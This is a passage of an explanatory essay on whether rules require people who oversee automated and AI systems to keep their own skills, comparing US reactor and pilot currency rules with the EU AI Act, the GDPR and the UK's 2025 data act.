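Some regulators require practice rather than leaving it to employers. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, which are among the most detailed. To keep an active licence, an operator must do the job for at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, roughly a ninth of a full-time job.

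An operator who does not meet the requirement must complete 40 hours of the work under supervision before returning. Every licence holder must also pass an operating test each year and practise responding to specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

They also let an operator who has been away too long regain the right to work alone by completing a week of supervised work. Meanwhile, the plant must fill the post with someone qualified. Lost practice therefore leads to retraining, whereas in the claimed loop it becomes a reason to abolish the job.

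American rules require airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in a type of aircraft in the previous 90 days before they can serve on that type. Pilots can easily meet this minimum without practising much else, because automation can fly most of the route between takeoff and landing.

A practice requirement maintains only the skills people use to meet it. The long-haul captains in the study by Haslbeck and colleagues had been landing about three times as often as the American minimum, yet about a quarter of them strayed outside licensing limits when they had to land by hand. Casner's pilots flew hundreds of hours a year and still struggled to navigate without the flight computer. If the hospital required its radiologists to spend 56 hours a quarter reviewing AI drafts, they would get plenty of practice reviewing drafts but not necessarily reading scans.

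### The audit of 2016

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted that pilots were making more errors when flying manually. It encouraged but did not require airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights, because constant use of automation does not reinforce the skill. Later that year, a joint government-industry working group also recommended that pilots get opportunities to practise.

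According to Gan and Gan, a 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The agency was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

The audit found that the FAA could not easily tell whether pilots had followed the advice. Most organisations that use AI would probably face the same difficulty, because software usually logs what a reviewer approved but not whether they worked out the answer themselves. A company that tells staff to practise without AI would need to record when they do, and test them, to know whether the advice had any effect.

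### What the EU's AI Act asks of reviewers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, passed in 2024, contains no comparable practice requirement. Three of its articles concern the people who supervise AI.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning enough knowledge to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. A radiologist could have excellent AI literacy and still be unable to find a tumour. The article began to apply in February 2025, but later that year the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one requiring governments and the Commission itself to encourage AI literacy.

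Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in medicine, hiring and policing. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them. These requirements apply mainly to the product. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, because trained people often followed wrong advice in the experiments.

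For some systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't prevent both people from deferring to the system.

Article 26 of the Act comes closest to requiring skill. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But, as Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how people should maintain that competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify it for times when an automated component is unavailable. An employer could reasonably cite a diploma from 20 years ago, and a strict regulator could reply that the diploma is weak evidence of present competence, but the Act contains no test that either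 could apply.

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, neither article binds anyone in December 2026. The imaginary hospital has until August 2028, because its AI would probably count as a medical device.

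### The GDPR's test of meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

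Regulators do not let a company avoid the article by having an employee give every decision token approval. According to the World Economic Forum piece, the employee's part in the decision must be meaningful, so they need the power to reverse it and enough understanding to assess all the relevant information.

Courts have looked at how much people actually contribute to automated decisions. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in deciding to deactivate certain drivers' accounts. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

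In one way, this test is more demanding than the AI Act. If reviewers gradually lost the knowledge to question the AI, decisions that once had meaningful human involvement could become solely automated, even though the same people still signed them. The organisation might then be breaking the law without having changed its procedures.

In practice, the test is a weak guard against such a slow decline. It applies only to significant decisions about individuals, so it does not cover someone who reviews software. It does not require regular checks of reviewers' competence, and usually nobody will examine that competence until a person complains. When one of the exceptions for contracts or consent applies, the person can demand that a human intervene, but that human may be one of the reviewers whose ability to catch errors has declined.

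### Britain's looser rules on automated decisions

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

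The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. It requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things such as someone's health or reliability. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act itself does not require reviewers to show what they can do unaided.

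The change makes it easier to remove reviewers from routine decisions, whatever the reason. A lender whose staff once reviewed every application could now legally have them review only the decisions that people contest. This might improve review, since a few people with enough time could examine each contested case properly. But those people would see few ordinary cases, and they would need to have learned the work somewhere. They would also never see mistakes that nobody contests, such as the AI approving a loan it should have refused.

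| Rule | Must reviewers or operators practise? | Must they show competence in a test? |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators | Yes, a minimum number of shifts each quarter | Yes, every year |
| US airline pilots' 90-day rule | Yes, three takeoffs and landings | Not under this rule |
| AI Act, Article 4 | No | No, staff need general knowledge of AI |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | No, the system must allow effective oversight |
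| AI Act, Article 26 | No | No, they need competence but the Act sets no test |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No, but a token reviewer does not count |
| UK Act of 2025 | No | No, but involvement must be meaningful to count |

### What a rule on competence would have to settle

The European and British laws require more than a person's presence, but none requires that person to prove they can do the work without AI. The World Economic Forum article recommends that oversight rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system. Gan and Gan would first set a target, such as catching a stated share of a particular kind of error with the checker switched off. They would then require reviewers to have enough skill above that target to keep meeting it until retraining takes effect.

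Such a rule might require each of the hospital's radiologists to read a set number of scans alone every quarter and take a yearly test on scans with known diagnoses, some paired with a wrong AI draft. Anyone who failed would read under supervision until they passed, much as a reactor operator who has missed too many shifts works under supervision before returning.

The rule would be expensive for a small clinic, which might give up a useful AI rather than comply. It would also be wasteful where people add nothing to an automated check, as with the steps of a computer-checked proof. A regulator could limit the rule to work where errors are grave and the organisation relies on people to catch them. If an organisation names its reviewers as a safeguard when it seeks approval for an AI system, the regulator could fairly ask it to show how many errors they catch.
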